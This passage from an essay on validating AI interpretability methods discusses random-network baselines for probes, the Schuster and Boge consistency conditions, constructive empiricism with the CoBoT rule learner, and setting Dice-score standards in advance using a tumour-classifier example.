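An explanation can also pass a test by chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains many small regions, and the analysis had not corrected for testing so many. If researchers test 1,000 regions at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

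*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of its internal values correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove this error, but not a second one that involves probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal values to find out what information those values contain. Even in a random network, different words produce different values, so a probe can learn which values go with positive reviews.

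*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network with many random copies of it:

**p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)**

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. A small p means a random network would rarely score as high.

Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes that predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but the probes' success on those layers is not evidence that training put it there.

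The same comparison would help with a tissue heatmap. A researcher could make maps from 100 untrained copies of the classifier and measure how much they overlap with the tumour outlines. If their average Dice score were 0.5, a score of 0.63 from the trained classifier would be much less impressive. As with the scrambling test, a good result would not show whether the classifier responds to tumour or to bright pixels.

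### When agreement between methods is evidence

If Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley values all point to the same cells, the explanation seems more credible. Schuster and Boge argue that such agreement is valuable only if each method is also reliable by itself, and only if the methods can disagree. They set out four conditions:

| | Explanations should be similar for | Explanations should differ for |
|---|---|---|
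| One method | Similar predictions or similar models | Clearly different predictions or models |
| Two methods with the same purpose | The same prediction or model | Clearly different predictions or models |

What counts as similar enough depends on the context, so the researcher has to set a tolerance for each condition. Schuster and Boge also allow exceptions, since the same explanation can sometimes be right for two different inputs.

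Popular methods have failed to meet some of these conditions. Rudin shows nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so two very different predictions get nearly the same explanation. Some methods produced maps that hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network, so very different models got similar explanations.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Schuster and Boge cite the biologist Richard Levins, who called truth "the intersection of independent lies". Suppose a method highlights the tumour 90% of the time if the classifier responds to tumour, and 20% of the time if it responds to something else. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, one heatmap that highlights the tumour raises the probability of the tumour explanation to 0.82. A second method with the same rates that also highlights the tumour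 raises it to 0.95 if its errors are independent of the first method's. If the two methods always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.82.

Explanation methods often share sources of error. LIME and many versions of Shapley values both run the model on altered inputs, so inputs unlike the training data could mislead both. A researcher can detect some shared errors by applying both methods to a scrambled network. If the methods still highlight the same cells, their agreement has little to do with what the classifier learned. This check would not catch misleading agreement on a suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example, because the model does depend on age.

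Disagreement between two methods doesn't always mean that one has failed. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for the classifier to make its prediction, one method might highlight the left tumour and the other the right.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody yet knows how strongly their conditions correlate with correct explanations. They also write that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because the right answer is unknown. That claim is too strong, because anyone who can run the model can test an explanation of it on new inputs, and a stain is much less likely than another heatmap to share an error with Grad-CAM.

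### Does an explanation have to be true, or only fit?

If many explanations fit equally well, one response is to stop asking which is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a view of this kind, constructive empiricism, in 1980. He argued that a scientific theory should fit what people can observe, and that scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about things they can't observe. If two theories fit equally well, scientists may choose the more useful one.

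In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this view to black-box models. (This is not the Müller of the Alzheimer's study.) They require a theory of a model to agree with every output observed so far, to predict new outputs to a standard the user set in advance, and to be easy to revise when it fails. Among theories that meet these requirements, users may choose one because it is short or convenient.

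Their program, CoBoT, builds such a theory out of rules. Each rule gives a range for each of a few features and the label the model assigns to inputs within those ranges. An existing explanation method, such as LIME, chooses which features to use for each input. The program replaces any rule that a new observation contradicts.

CoBoT was tested on a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. Using one explanation method and at most two features per rule, it produced a theory with 72 rules that matched the network on 87% of new inputs. Using LIME and at most four features per rule, it produced a theory with 13 rules that matched the network on 98%. Both theories also fitted all the earlier observations, but CoBoT revises its rules until they do, so that fit is no evidence for either theory and only the results on new inputs could show that one was better.

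Even this test is easier than it sounds, because the program chooses the features for a new input by running the explanation method on the network's actual answer. The choice of features can therefore reveal the label. Müller and colleagues note that one set of features was particularly indicative of a single class.

Constructive empiricists still need demanding tests. The tumour and bright-pixel explanations may both fit every slide in a hospital's archive, but they predict different outputs for a brightened slide. Those outputs are observable too, so a constructive empiricist has the same reason as anyone else to check them.

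The view matters more for claims about how a network works inside. Müller and colleagues treat a model's true reasoning as unobservable. This is reasonable for a user who can see only the answers, but someone with the network's files can read and change every neuron. An explanation that names the wrong neurons can then fail to fit what that person observes, as "only A matters" did.

### Setting a standard before the test

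If a researcher chooses the cut-off for success after seeing the score, passing is not evidence for an explanation, because it will pass whether it is true or false. For example, a researcher who sees a Dice score of 0.63 can set the cut-off at 0.6, but could have set it at 0.5 if the score had been 0.53.

Fixing one cut-off in advance solves this problem but not the one Boge and Mosig raise, that any exact cut-off is arbitrary. A researcher can avoid both problems by stating beforehand how likely each range of results would be under each explanation. In this made-up example, both explanations start with a probability of 0.5.

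| Dice score | Probability if the classifier responds to tumour | Probability if it responds to bright pixels | Probability of the tumour explanation after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.63 now supports the tumour explanation by an amount fixed in advance. The boundaries between ranges still affect the result, but they would matter less with narrower ranges or a smooth curve.

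Realistic numbers for the table are hard to find. The researcher needs to know what a bad explanation would score, which they could estimate by scoring heatmaps from untrained networks and maps that mark all the tissue. They also need to know the best score they can reasonably expect. If two pathologists outline the same slides and their outlines agree only to a Dice score of 0.8, it would be unreasonable to demand 0.9 from a heatmap. Both estimates should come from slides that the researcher won't use in the test.

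Lee and colleagues likewise ask for clear criteria for success or failure before anyone relies on an explanation to repair a model. Exploratory work doesn't need such criteria, because its purpose is to find hypotheses. The researcher then has to test those hypotheses on new data.

A written plan, dated and published before the experiment, would let other people check that the standard did not change. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many of their published findings turned out to be false positives. For the stain test, the plan should specify the slides, the cut-off for hot pixels and how to measure overlap. It should also specify how the researcher will check the alignment and the outlines, and which faults would exclude a slide. Otherwise, the researcher could check the alignment only on slides where the explanation had failed, and so exclude only failures.
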